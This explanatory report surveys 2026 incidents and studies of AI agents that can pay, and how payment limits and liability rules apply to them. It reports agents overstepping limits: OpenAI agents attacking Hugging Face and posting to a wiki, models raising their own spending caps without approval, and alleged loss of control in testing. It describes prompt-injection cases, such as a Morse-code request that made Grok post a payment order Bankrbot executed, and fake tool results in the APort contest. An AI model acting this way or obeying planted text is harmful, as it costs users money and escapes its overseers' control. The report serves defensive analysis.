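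OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation the same day. Five weeks is reasonable for an investigation of that size, and the outside report let readers compare the company's account with another. OpenAI would have done better still to give Delangue and other defenders a provisional timeline in July.

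The wiki had no security team to notice an attack and no blog on which to announce one. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. If the history had also disappeared, the public might never have heard about the incident. OpenAI said it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways, but didn't mention the wiki's operator.

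### Whether a reporting standard already existed

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints OpenAI's explanation. The company said it had followed an ordinary security procedure in the Hugging Face case because the attack had harmed another company's security. It considered the wiki posts misalignment, which it had traditionally treated as a research question, and thought they were similar to examples it had already published. It also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation or use.

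The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the two cases differ but disputes the claim about standards. OpenAI had signed the EU's general-purpose AI code, whose safety chapter, including the reporting deadlines, had applied since August 2025. The article also cites the Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers hadn't discouraged an investigation.

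The critics are right about Hugging Face, where the code offered at least a starting point. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, and lawyers may disagree about how far the code applies to such models. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, was also involved.

OpenAI has a better case for not reporting the wiki incident. Thousands of unwanted posts on a nearly abandoned site are a nuisance, but it would be hard to call them serious harm to property or a serious cybersecurity breach, so the code may not have required a report. That still doesn't explain OpenAI's silence, because it could have told the site's owner that its software was posting there without being required to. A report under the code would also have gone to regulators, so the public might still not have known about the incident even if OpenAI had filed one.

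The wiki posts could also have served as a warning. They began almost two months before the attack on Hugging Face and showed that agents could reach outside websites when they weren't supposed to. Other companies running similar tests would have had reason to check their own systems. This is the best argument for reporting near misses and minor incidents, even though most will turn out to be unimportant.

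Eleven days after its statement, OpenAI opened its public list and released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how it will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues, which might have helped the team that noticed the warning signs in May. The misalignment framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to publish and can change the rules. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers external reporting of "critical safety incidents", the term California's law uses.

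### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair and unlawful business practices, alleging that it failed to stop its agents from attacking Hugging Face and deceived the public about that attack and similar incidents. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) adds that the state wants civil penalties and stronger safeguards. A public-interest nonprofit has also sued over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

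Much of the state's complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding information. It alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. It says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

These are allegations, which OpenAI can contest in court. According to a summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company says it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces. That may well be true, but it is a weak reason to withhold details, because labs facing the same problem would have the most to learn from them.

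The figure of 80 is over four times the number of entries on OpenAI's public list in mid-October. The difference doesn't prove that the company hid cases, because one entry can cover many events, the state and the company may define a loss of control differently, and some cases may still have been under investigation. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing a one-line entry for each case, giving its date, whether it affected anyone outside the company and, if so, when OpenAI told them.

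## Losses and security tests involving agents that can pay

An agent can lose its user's money only if it has a way to pay. How much it can lose depends on its payment limits and who enforces them. Few losses are on public record, and most of them involve cryptocurrency, but several tests in 2026 compared different kinds of limits.

### How an agent gets the power to pay

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with card details the user has stored in a browser or with a shop. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports that a group of global banks warned this could expose card details and weaken payment security.

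Some people instead give an agent the username and password for their bank account. The agent can then generally do whatever the customer can do online, so the only outside limits are those the bank already sets for the customer.

A cryptocurrency wallet is an account that anyone with its secret key can pay from. Software can use one without passing a bank's identity checks. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) therefore expects agents to try out payments with cryptocurrency before regulated finance.

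The newest method is a signed mandate, a record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy or pay for, from whom, and up to what amount. The digital signature lets a shop or payment company check that nobody has changed the mandate since the user approved it. A mandate can give the agent much less authority than a password would, because it can limit the agent to one shop and one sum.

### Where a limit can be enforced

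Suppose a user wants the invoice assistant to pay at most $500 at a time. There are three places to enforce that limit.

| Place | How it works | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The prompt tells the model not to pay more than $500 | Planted text, or the model's own mistake |
| The agent's software | Code checks each payment request before sending it | A bug, or a route to the account that skips the code |
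| The payment service | The bank or wallet company refuses larger payments | A limit that is too generous, or someone who raises it |

A limit in code also has to restrict the actions that can cause large losses. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined agents that trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. One agent can only buy options, and its code caps the purchases, so it can never lose more than it paid. Another, by default, sells options without holding anything to cover them. Each sale brings in money at first but can later lose many times that amount, and a $500 cap on purchases would do little to limit the loss.

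Payment services can also limit losses by keeping the agent's money separate. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Robinhood, a US broker, isolates the funds in its accounts for agents, sets limits and provides a kill switch.

A spending cap protects the user only if the agent can't change it. In *I-HITL*, a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that nine of ten models raised their own cap without human approval in at least one run. The wallet provider then added a warning to its documentation.

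### The transfer through Grok and Bankrbot

On 4 May 2026 a payment agent called Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, to a stranger. The tokens came from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its service, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says an attacker reportedly sent Grok's wallet a membership token, which other reports say widened what the wallet could transfer. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message. Grok's public reply contained a payment instruction addressed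 to Bankrbot, which carried it out.

Grok did an ordinary translation, and Bankrbot obeyed it because Grok's account controlled the wallet. The mistake was that Bankrbot treated anything Grok posted as an order from the wallet's owner. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the developers left that block out when they rewrote the agent, so the exposure began with the rewrite. Testing the old block after the rewrite would have revealed that it was missing.

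Anyone could see the loss without investigating, because Bankrbot announced the transfer publicly and the blockchain recorded it. Recovery depended on the recipient's cooperation. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. TodayOnChain's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* valued the full transfer at $174,000, which makes the unreturned 20% worth about $35,000.

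Bankr added a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed wallet owners to other controls, including a setting that stops replies on X from triggering payments. The block closes one route for payment orders, while a list of approved recipients, which Bankr's documentation also describes, could have stopped a payment to a stranger however the order arrived. But an optional setting does little to protect a wallet whose owner may not be monitoring it.

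*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a case from the AI Incident Database in which someone allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make a trading agent called AIXBT transfer 55.5 ETH, a cryptocurrency. The prompts reportedly came through the agent's dashboard. If so, the attacker used the operator's own controls, and a filter for text planted in web pages or emails would not have stopped the transfer.

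### Lobstar Wilde's donation

In February 2026 a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger far more than they had asked for. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

According to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, a user on X asked the agent on 22 February for 4 SOL, worth about $300, for a medical expense. The agent instead sent 52.4 million of its own tokens, all it had. The user may have made up the medical expense, but that wouldn't explain the size of the transfer, which the press reported as an error.

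DEXTools puts the tokens' value at about $250,000, while Barrientos, in *Epic Crypto Fail*, puts it at $450,000. The estimates may differ partly because the token's price later rose from $0.0038 to about $0.011, according to HODL FM. At those prices, the tokens were worth about $200,000 and $580,000. None of these values shows what anyone could have sold the tokens for. The recipient sold some of them for about $40,000, according to TodayOnChain's *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Sends $442K to Beggar*. Since the tokens had been a gift, Pash may have lost little of the original $50,000.

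According to DEXTools, Pash's explanation was that the agent's session had reset and the agent had lost its record of its own state. Barrientos blames a technical error in the interface the agent used. Some users suspected a publicity stunt to promote the token, but HODL FM found no public confirmation. The transfer was public from the start, so it was discovered immediately. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) notes that blockchain transactions are irreversible, which left any recovery up to the recipient.

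A $500 cap per payment, enforced outside the model, would have stopped both this transfer and the one from Grok's wallet. The cap would have had to apply to the dollar value of every token, because a limit on SOL alone wouldn't have covered Lobstar Wilde's own tokens. A list of approved recipients would also have stopped both transfers, but it wouldn't work for an agent meant to give small sums to strangers.

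### Cards and bank accounts

Few losses through cards or bank accounts are public. Most evidence concerns agents that log in to accounts or attempt payments. In October 2026 CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that major US banks were detecting agents they hadn't vetted, often because customers had given the agents their passwords in breach of the banks' terms. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks blocking agents and changing their terms, and reports that some agents had tried to make transactions.

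Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, cites sources at several banks who said agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. That would be more serious than password sharing, but it is hard for a bank to establish because the bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). CBS News and Tom's Hardware both draw on one Axios report, so their stories don't confirm each other.

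The shortage of card cases doesn't show that cards are safer than wallets, because banks keep their customers' payments private, while anyone can look up a transfer on a public blockchain. However, banks can sometimes stop or reverse a payment, so some attacks may have caused no lasting loss.

### How well models spend money on their own

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of which tried to cheat. The models paid in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Three models completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error, but nine fell for a scam at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price made up 79% of the scams that worked.

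A cap on each payment would miss most of these. If a seller charges $20 twice, both payments are well under a $500 cap. The payment service would need to compare each charge with earlier ones and with the advertised price.

The researchers also estimated that $21 to $71 of every $100 spent was wasted, depending on the model. They included the cost of running the model and counted poor answers to 76 research questions as partly wasted money, so these figures mostly measure poor value rather than theft.

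### The same attacks with and without an outside check

APort, which develops a system for checking agents' payments, ran a public contest from March to August 2026. Participants competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk an agent at a simulated bank into paying someone its policy didn't allow. They produced 4,371 usable attacks. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) then replayed these attacks against 14 models.

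The replay compared two designs. In one, the bank carried out every transfer the model requested. In the other, a program first compared each request with the written policy. It checked details such as the recipient and the amount but not the conversation, so an attacker couldn't use the conversation to change how it applied the policy. The table shows what the program did at each of five policy levels.

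| Level | What the policy allowed | Requests checked | Requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 1,928 | 16 |
| 2 | Three recipients, up to $2,500 | 683 | 106 |
| 3 | One recipient, up to $500, with a daily cap | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | One recipient, up to $1,000, with caps and an audit code | 24,951 | 79 |
| 5 | No payments at all | 9,385 | 9,385 |

Levels 2 to 4 give the fairest comparison, because their policies allowed some recipients and not others. Without the check, models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or 0.18%. With the check, they never paid one in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a successful payment to an approved recipient. Many runs reused attacks from the same participant, so Uchibeke uses the 790 contest sessions behind them to calculate an upper limit on the rate of forbidden payments with the check. By the 3/*n*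 rule, that limit is 0.38% per session.

The 140 failures came from only 24 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. In 111 of the failures, the attacker's message included a fake result from the bank's verification tool, which made it look as though the recipient had already passed a check. This trick resembles the forged labels that Choi and colleagues used against coding and browser agents. The fake result worked on seven of the 14 models when they received the whole conversation, but the outside check still found that the recipient wasn't on the list.

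Five models never paid a forbidden recipient even without the check. Relying on a good model alone would still be risky, because participants had written their attacks for the contest's agent and couldn't adapt them to each model in the replay, whereas a real thief could.

Uchibeke founded APort, which is a conflict of interest, but released the data and counted completed payments instead of relying on anyone's judgement. The lack of legitimate customers in the test is a more important gap, because without them it can't show how often the check would block payments that people want. The attackers also talked to the agent directly, so their attacks were closer to jailbreaks than to planted text. That probably matters little for the check, which ignores the reason for a request.

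Level 1 most closely matches an invoice assistant that may pay any new supplier. At that level, the check blocked fewer than 1% of requests, all because of amount and limit rules, and it would let through a forged invoice for $2,000. Even at the stricter levels, the check can confirm that a recipient is on the list but not that the user owes the recipient money.

### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

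Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to make an agent's authority easier to check. If the user is present, the agent puts together an order, the shop signs it, and the user approves the final version on a screen that no language model controls. The order approval and the payment approval each contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's signed order, so nobody can use them to pay for a different order.

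Version 0.2, released in April 2026, also lets an agent buy things while the user is away. The user first signs a mandate that sets limits, such as which shops the agent may use and how much it may spend. The agent then signs each purchase with its own key, and the shop and the payment companies are supposed to check the purchase against those limits.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, listed 48 threats to this version across five ways of setting it up. They rated eight of the threats as high risk in at least one setup. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated five attacks that together covered all eight high-risk threats.

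They conclude that a valid signature doesn't prove that a purchase matches what the user wanted. The signature protects an order after approval, but an attacker can mislead the agent beforehand through a product listing or a tool's output. With the forged invoice, the assistant could prepare a payment to the fraudster's account, and the user could sign it without noticing that the account number had changed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) likewise observes that AP2 gives strong guarantees about what the agent carries out but doesn't constrain how it decides.

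The count of eight depends heavily on the scoring formula. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 of OWASP's AIVSS, which averages the CVSS score with the score for the agent's own characteristics. Misleading the agent before it prepares an order has a CVSS score of 8.3 and an agent score of 6.5:

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2 (high)

With the same inputs, OWASP's newer formula, version 0.8, gives 9.4, which is critical. Reusing an old mandate has a CVSS score of 8.9. The older formula lowers this to between 6.3 and 6.7, which is medium, while version 0.8 would raise it above 9. Some of the other 40 threats may therefore deserve as much attention as the eight.

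Aviv and colleagues also assume that companies implement AP2's rules correctly. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found 14 vulnerabilities in Google's sample code for version 0.2. Three come from the specification itself, which leaves limits on who may receive money unenforced, although a user who signs a mandate for one supplier would reasonably expect that limit to be enforced. The researchers confirmed one of the 14 on a running server and established the rest from the code. A company's finished product might not have the same vulnerabilities.

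Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that, after a purchase goes wrong, AP2's records can show what information each participant received, although they don't stop purchases the user didn't approve.

### Signed payments that allow too much

A wallet can sign a payment whose details all look right and still give away more authority than the user intended. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the University of Notre Dame, describes a user who lets an agent spend up to $25 at a coffee seller by Friday. The wallet signs a permission with the right seller, amount and date. In this type of permission, the date limits only when someone can activate it. Once it is activated, whoever controls the seller's key can send the $25 to any address, even months later.

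The study defines safety in terms of everything a signature makes possible. Let *M* be the set of all series of payments that the user's mandate allows, and *A* the set of all those that someone holding the signed permission could carry out. The permission is safe only if

*A* ⊆ *M*

so a single possible payment outside *M* makes it unsafe. To pass, a permission must fix who receives the money, cap the total and limit when the money can move. A daily limit of $10 doesn't satisfy a $25 cap if the permission lasts a week, because it allows $70 in all.

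The researchers generated 2,130 signed payment requests and permissions and ran 62,979 programs that tried to misuse them. The programs found a way to break the mandate with 1,680 of the 2,130. The table shows how many of those 1,680 each kind of check accepted.

| Check | Unsafe items accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 | 50% |
| Simulate it and look for leftover permissions | 630 | 38% |
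| Compare recipient, amount, currency and network | 570 | 34% |
| Compare those details and the expiry date | 295 | 18% |
| Allow only approved addresses, with matching amount and currency | 646 | 38% |
| Closure, the researchers' own checker | 0 | 0% |

The study emphasises 265 unsafe items that passed both the expiry-date and approved-address checks, though they weren't equally dangerous. Ninety resembled the coffee example, and 30 were pairs that authorised the same payment twice, as might happen when an agent retries. Another 90 became valid too early, and 55 broke the mandate by a tiny amount of money or a single second.

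A check outside the model can fail badly if the person asking for the money gets to define the correct payment. One payment system checks a signed payment against requirements that the seller supplies. Of 780 unsafe items to which that check applied, it accepted 690 when the seller wrote the requirements and 120 when they came from the user's mandate.

Closure also accepted all 450 safe items, and its typical decision took at most 12 millionths of a second. The researchers wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, so a mistake common to both could go unnoticed. A separate automated search found no way to misuse anything Closure had accepted, though the search also missed seven of the 56 unsafe items in its sample. Because the researchers generated the items, the results don't show how often real wallets sign unsafe ones. Closure also relies on the mandate being correct, so if a forged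 invoice had already added a fraudster's account to the mandate, Closure would accept the payment.

### Checking a limit after the payment

Someone can also check after the payment whether the agent kept to its limits. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's provider deposit money to back specific promises, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list. A user who suspects a breach files a claim, and an independent verifier compares the promise with the agent's logs. The provider keeps those logs, but the system stores digital fingerprints of them elsewhere so that the provider can't alter them without detection.

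In tests on three sets of agent tasks, not all of which involved payments, the system detected a breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The detection rate rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded more information in a structured form, while false alarms stayed at about 7%. Many of the missed breaches depended on facts that appeared only in the conversation, such as whether the user had agreed to an action. The invoice assistant's developer could avoid that problem by storing each confirmation of a new account as a separate record, with the account number, the supplier and the time.

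## Deciding whether a payment agent may be released before its flaws are known

Suppose the invoice assistant's developer has spent months attacking its own product and has fixed every flaw its staff found, but others almost certainly remain. The developer can release the assistant and learn about them from live use, or keep testing while its future customers go on paying invoices by hand. If it releases early, some customers will lose money as the remaining flaws are discovered, so it needs to work out which customers would lose money and how much.

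### The case for release

Testing can't find every attack, so a developer that waited for a flawless agent would never release one. In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI*. OpenAI was discussing its Atlas browser, which it attacks with its own AI system to find weaknesses before criminals do. In a mock-up of one attack, planted text made the agent send a resignation email. A company that sells agents has an interest in lowering expectations, but David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which doesn't sell them, is just as doubtful that prompt injection can be fully solved.

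Test results have been better than this might suggest, but they still allow for a lot of theft. Even in the test where Claude models in auto mode resisted all 720 attempts, the attacks' true success rate could still be 0.4%. If 1,000 users a day met planted text, that would mean four hijacks a day. The test also repeated a fixed set of scenarios, whereas thieves would keep inventing new attacks, as people did in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

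Live use also produces situations that no tester would think to create. Suppose the assistant pays the wrong account only when two of a customer's suppliers have merged and the mailbox holds invoices under both names, which happens in one session in 100,000. A laboratory that simulates 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing this error, and no chance if its simulated suppliers never merge. A million users with one session a day would encounter the error about ten times on the first day.

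This argument is stronger for accidents than for attacks. Odd mailboxes turn up in ordinary use, but attackers search for weaknesses. A paid tester can do the same with a dummy bank, without risking anyone's money. Testers may be less persistent than thieves, so live use would still reveal something new about attacks, though less than about mergers.

The third argument is that payment systems already tolerate fraud. A card issuer could stop nearly all of it by refusing every unusual payment, but it would refuse a great many honest payments too, so it accepts some fraud. People who pay invoices by hand also get fooled, so a fair comparison counts only the losses that the assistant adds. If forged invoices hijack the assistant 50 times a day, and human bookkeepers would have fallen for 20 of the same invoices, the assistant adds 30 thefts. If the attacks are hidden in white text on a white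 page, the assistant adds all 50, because a person can't see the text.

Card fraud is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the companies that decide how much fraud to accept, such as banks, usually bear the losses. A developer that releases a payment agent early and leaves the losses with its customers has much less reason to be careful. Banks' existing checks may also work less well on agents. According to American Banker, two industry leaders told a conference in June that banks hadn't built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

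### The case against

Users of a new payment agent don't fully choose the risk they bear, because they turn on automatic payments without having the developer's test results. A supplier whose payment is misdirected never agreed to the risk at all. Developers can reply that people accept risks they can't measure whenever they install software. That is reasonable if the possible loss is small and the user knows how large it is. For example, the developer could state in the agent's settings that an attacker who hijacks it can take at most $200. Users can weigh that limit against the time the agent saves them, which they can't do with a general warning that AI sometimes makes mistakes.

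A second objection is that one attack works on many copies. A fraudster has to fool human bookkeepers one at a time, and they are gullible in different ways, whereas a million copies of the assistant run on the same model. The fraudster can test an invoice on their own account until it works, then send it to other customers. A repair to a hosted agent also reaches every copy at once, but the attacker moves first. An email to 100,000 customers can go out within an hour, while even OpenAI's quick repair of AgentForger may have taken four days.

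Some payments also can't be reversed, including cryptocurrency transfers and bank transfers where the thief has already moved the money elsewhere. This is a reason to choose the payment method carefully and to hold the first payment to any new account for a day, but it doesn't count against releasing an agent that works under those restrictions.

The strongest objection to early release as a way of learning is that the developer learns only from the losses it hears about. OpenAI had a complete record of its model spending someone else's test tokens but took 91 days to notice. During such a delay, users lose money while the developer learns nothing. Redirected invoice payments are easier to notice than stolen documents, since an unpaid supplier eventually complains. The developer can shorten the delay by sending each user a weekly list of accounts that the assistant has paid for the first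 time. A developer unwilling to do something like this shouldn't cite learning as a reason for release.

### An estimate of the losses

An invented example gives a sense of scale. The assistant has a million users. Each day 1,000 of them receive planted text, which hijacks the assistant 5% of the time, and a cap limits each hijack to $200:

1,000 × 0.05 × $200 = $10,000 a day

| Case | Loss per day | Over 30 days | Over 91 days |
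|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, $200 at risk | $10,000 | $300,000 | $910,000 |
| 1,000 exposures, $5,000 at risk | $250,000 | $7.5 million | $22.75 million |
| 100,000 exposures, $200 at risk | $1 million | $30 million | $91 million |

In the first case, the loss over 30 days averages only 30 cents per user, but about 1,500 people lose $200 each. The cap also has to apply to the total a hijack can take. If it applies to each payment separately, an attacker whose planted text triggers ten payments can take $2,000.

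The least reliable number is the 1,000 exposures a day, because the attacker controls it. An engineer can predict how often a pump will fail from how often similar pumps have failed, but a thief whose invoice works will send more of them. The last row of the table shows what happens if 100,000 go out each day. The thief will also drop the versions that fail. If the remaining invoice works 40% of the time, the daily loss rises from $1 million to $8 million. Sending several invoices to the same person also helps the thief.

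The $91 million figure is probably too pessimistic. At 5,000 thefts a day, complaints would arrive within days and most of a monitor's alerts would be correct, so a thief would find it hard to keep stealing that much for long. A thief could still steal a little for a long time or a lot very quickly. Searching old payment records can uncover slow theft, but fast theft may be over before staff have read the first complaint, so the developer needs an automatic way to stop it.

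A cap for each user doesn't limit the total loss, since a million users with $200 at risk still have $200 million at risk, so the developer also needs a limit on the whole service. If customers normally make 20,000 payments a day to new accounts, software could pause all such payments once the count reaches 30,000. On a normal day, a thief could then get about 10,000 payments through, worth $2 million at $200 each. The thief could also trigger the pause just to cause trouble, but paying invoices late does much less harm than losing money to theft.

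### Staged release or waiting

The developer could first release the assistant to 10,000 people, 1% of the planned million. If exposures fall in proportion, ten of these users would encounter planted text each day, leading to about 15 hijacks and $3,000 in losses over a month. If one victim in five notices and tells the developer, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96%. A full release would cause 100 times the losses over the same month, and the developer would learn little more about this attack.

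The result depends heavily on what share of victims report the theft. If only one in 100 does, the chance of a report during the trial falls to 14%, and a month without complaints is almost no evidence of safety. The developer should therefore measure the reporting rate before relying on the trial. It could stage harmless thefts from volunteers' accounts and count how many volunteers report them.

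Thieves may also ignore a small trial, since someone who finds an invoice that tricks the agent has good reason to save it until there are a million targets. A staged release therefore reveals accidents more reliably than attacks, so the developer should pay testers to attack the trial version. If the trial goes well, the developer should admit more users before raising the cap, because the cap is the main protection against whatever the trial missed.

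Delaying release has drawbacks too. Future customers keep paying invoices by hand and making their own mistakes, and a less careful rival may win them over. Whether another month of testing is worthwhile depends on how many new kinds of attack staff have been finding. If they found 12 in the first month, five in the second and one in the third, a fourth month will probably add little. If they are still finding 12 a month, the assistant isn't ready.

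Delaying release to add a particular safeguard is easier to justify than delaying it to wait for a better model. Engineers can build a confirmation step for new accounts in weeks, and releasing the assistant without one would mostly confirm what the developer already knows, that forged invoices work. The argument for learning from live use applies to unknown flaws, so it doesn't justify leaving a known one open.

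The developer can also get some of the benefits of live use without risking money. It could run the assistant on volunteers' real mailboxes but send the payment orders to a log instead of the bank. The volunteers would pay their invoices as usual, and staff would investigate every case where the assistant chose a different account or amount than the volunteer did. This would catch the merged suppliers and some forged invoices, but it would miss an invoice that fooled both the assistant and the volunteer. Volunteers might also be hard to find, since the assistant would save them no work.

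### Who pays for a hijacked payment

How the law treats a stolen payment depends mostly on whether the customer authorised it. That is hard to determine if the customer authorised an agent and a stranger misled the agent.

| Payment | Usual protection | Difficulty with a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer's debit card or bank transfer | For a lost or stolen card, liability usually stops at $50 if the customer reports it within two business days | Payments by someone the customer gave access to may count as authorised |
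| US credit card | Liability for unauthorised use stops at $50 | The bank may say the agent had authority to use the card |
| EU or UK bank payment | The customer usually bears at most €50 or £35 of an unauthorised payment | The bank may say the customer consented, or was grossly negligent |
| UK bank transfer made because of a scam | Refund of up to £85,000 | The rule has in mind a deceived person, and here the fraudster deceived software |
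| Cryptocurrency | Usually none | The transfer is final |

*Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article on American banks, explains the US exception under Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers. A payment isn't unauthorised if it came from someone to whom the customer gave access, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person was no longer authorised. No court or regulator has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group for the US banks that would otherwise have to pay, argues that the consumer may be liable when an agent makes the payment.

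A customer could cite the official commentary on Regulation E, which treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or password by fraud. The customer could argue that the person who planted the invoice really initiated the payment, and that the customer never gave that person access to anything. The bank could reply that the agent, not the thief, had the password and made the payment. Either argument might win. But Regulation E protects only consumers, so a small firm that used the assistant for its business couldn't rely on it.

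British customers may be better protected. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, which gives the receiving firm a reason to keep thieves from opening accounts. The rule also covers very small businesses, and redirected invoices are a typical example of the fraud it addresses. If software read the invoice instead of a clerk, a payment company might well argue that nobody deceived the customer, though it would be odd for a business to lose its refund for that reason.

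European law also lets developers take on a defined share of the responsibility. A company licensed as a payment initiation service can order payments from a customer's bank account. If a payment turns out to be unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and can recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. A developer whose agent logs in with the customer's password has no such defined share of the responsibility.

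Card companies can be more generous than banks in covering customers' losses. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes Agent Purchase Protection, which extends the card's safeguards to purchases by AI agents. American Express earns a fee on each purchase and can often take disputed money back from the shop. A bank that has sent a transfer to a fraudster can't recover the money that way.

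### What banks' new terms say

In the last months of 2026, American banks moved the risk of outside agents onto customers. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that in October Citi said it didn't let such agents log in or make transactions. Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable, and that a person should approve money leaving an account.

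Wells Fargo went further in terms that took effect on 24 November. Colliander reports that under these terms the bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent goes beyond what the customer allowed, and accepts no duty to check the agent's authority. The bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), states more mildly that requests "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

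Wells Fargo customers must also withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof that they did and show it if the bank asks. This fits Regulation E's exception, which lasts until the customer notifies the bank. The bank explains that customers can withdraw access outside its systems, where it can't always see it happen. That's a fair point, but Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it carried on anyway.

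The terms extend a rule that already applied to people. The May version, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), made customers responsible for payments by anyone they had appointed to use the account, "including those you did not want or intend". An agent looks much like a careless bookkeeper to the bank, but customers can't inspect a model the way they can interview a bookkeeper. They could also sue a bookkeeper who stole from them, but they will probably never find out who wrote the forged invoice.

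JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on 27 October to make customers who give an outside AI tool access to their accounts responsible for all the losses. Citi's November terms apply even if someone hacks the tool or it leaks the customer's password, but they don't cover Citi's own agents. That exemption favours the bank's products, but it also has a better justification, since Citi can test and monitor an agent that it runs itself.

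Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms apply only as far as the law allows. Lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law (Law360, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*). Regulators are also reportedly looking at whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). Until regulators or the courts decide, a developer should assume that the bank will refuse to pay.

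A signed mandate might settle some disputes, but it can also work against a fraud victim. If a forged invoice put the fraudster's account number into the mandate before the customer signed it, the bank can use the signature as its best evidence that the customer authorized the payment.

### What developers owe

Developers limit their liability too. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's May 2025 business terms and Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms cap that liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the small firm behind the invoice assistant paid $50,000 a year for its model, it could normally recover at most $50,000, even if its customers had lost $300,000. If the firm gave its own customers similar terms and charged them $20 a month, each could recover up to $240. That would cover a $200 theft but less than 5% of a $5,000 one.

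Some companies accept even less responsibility. Robinhood's terms make the user assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to the technology site XOOMAR, which credits American Banker. However, Robinhood's separate accounts and spending limits let users decide how much money to put at risk.

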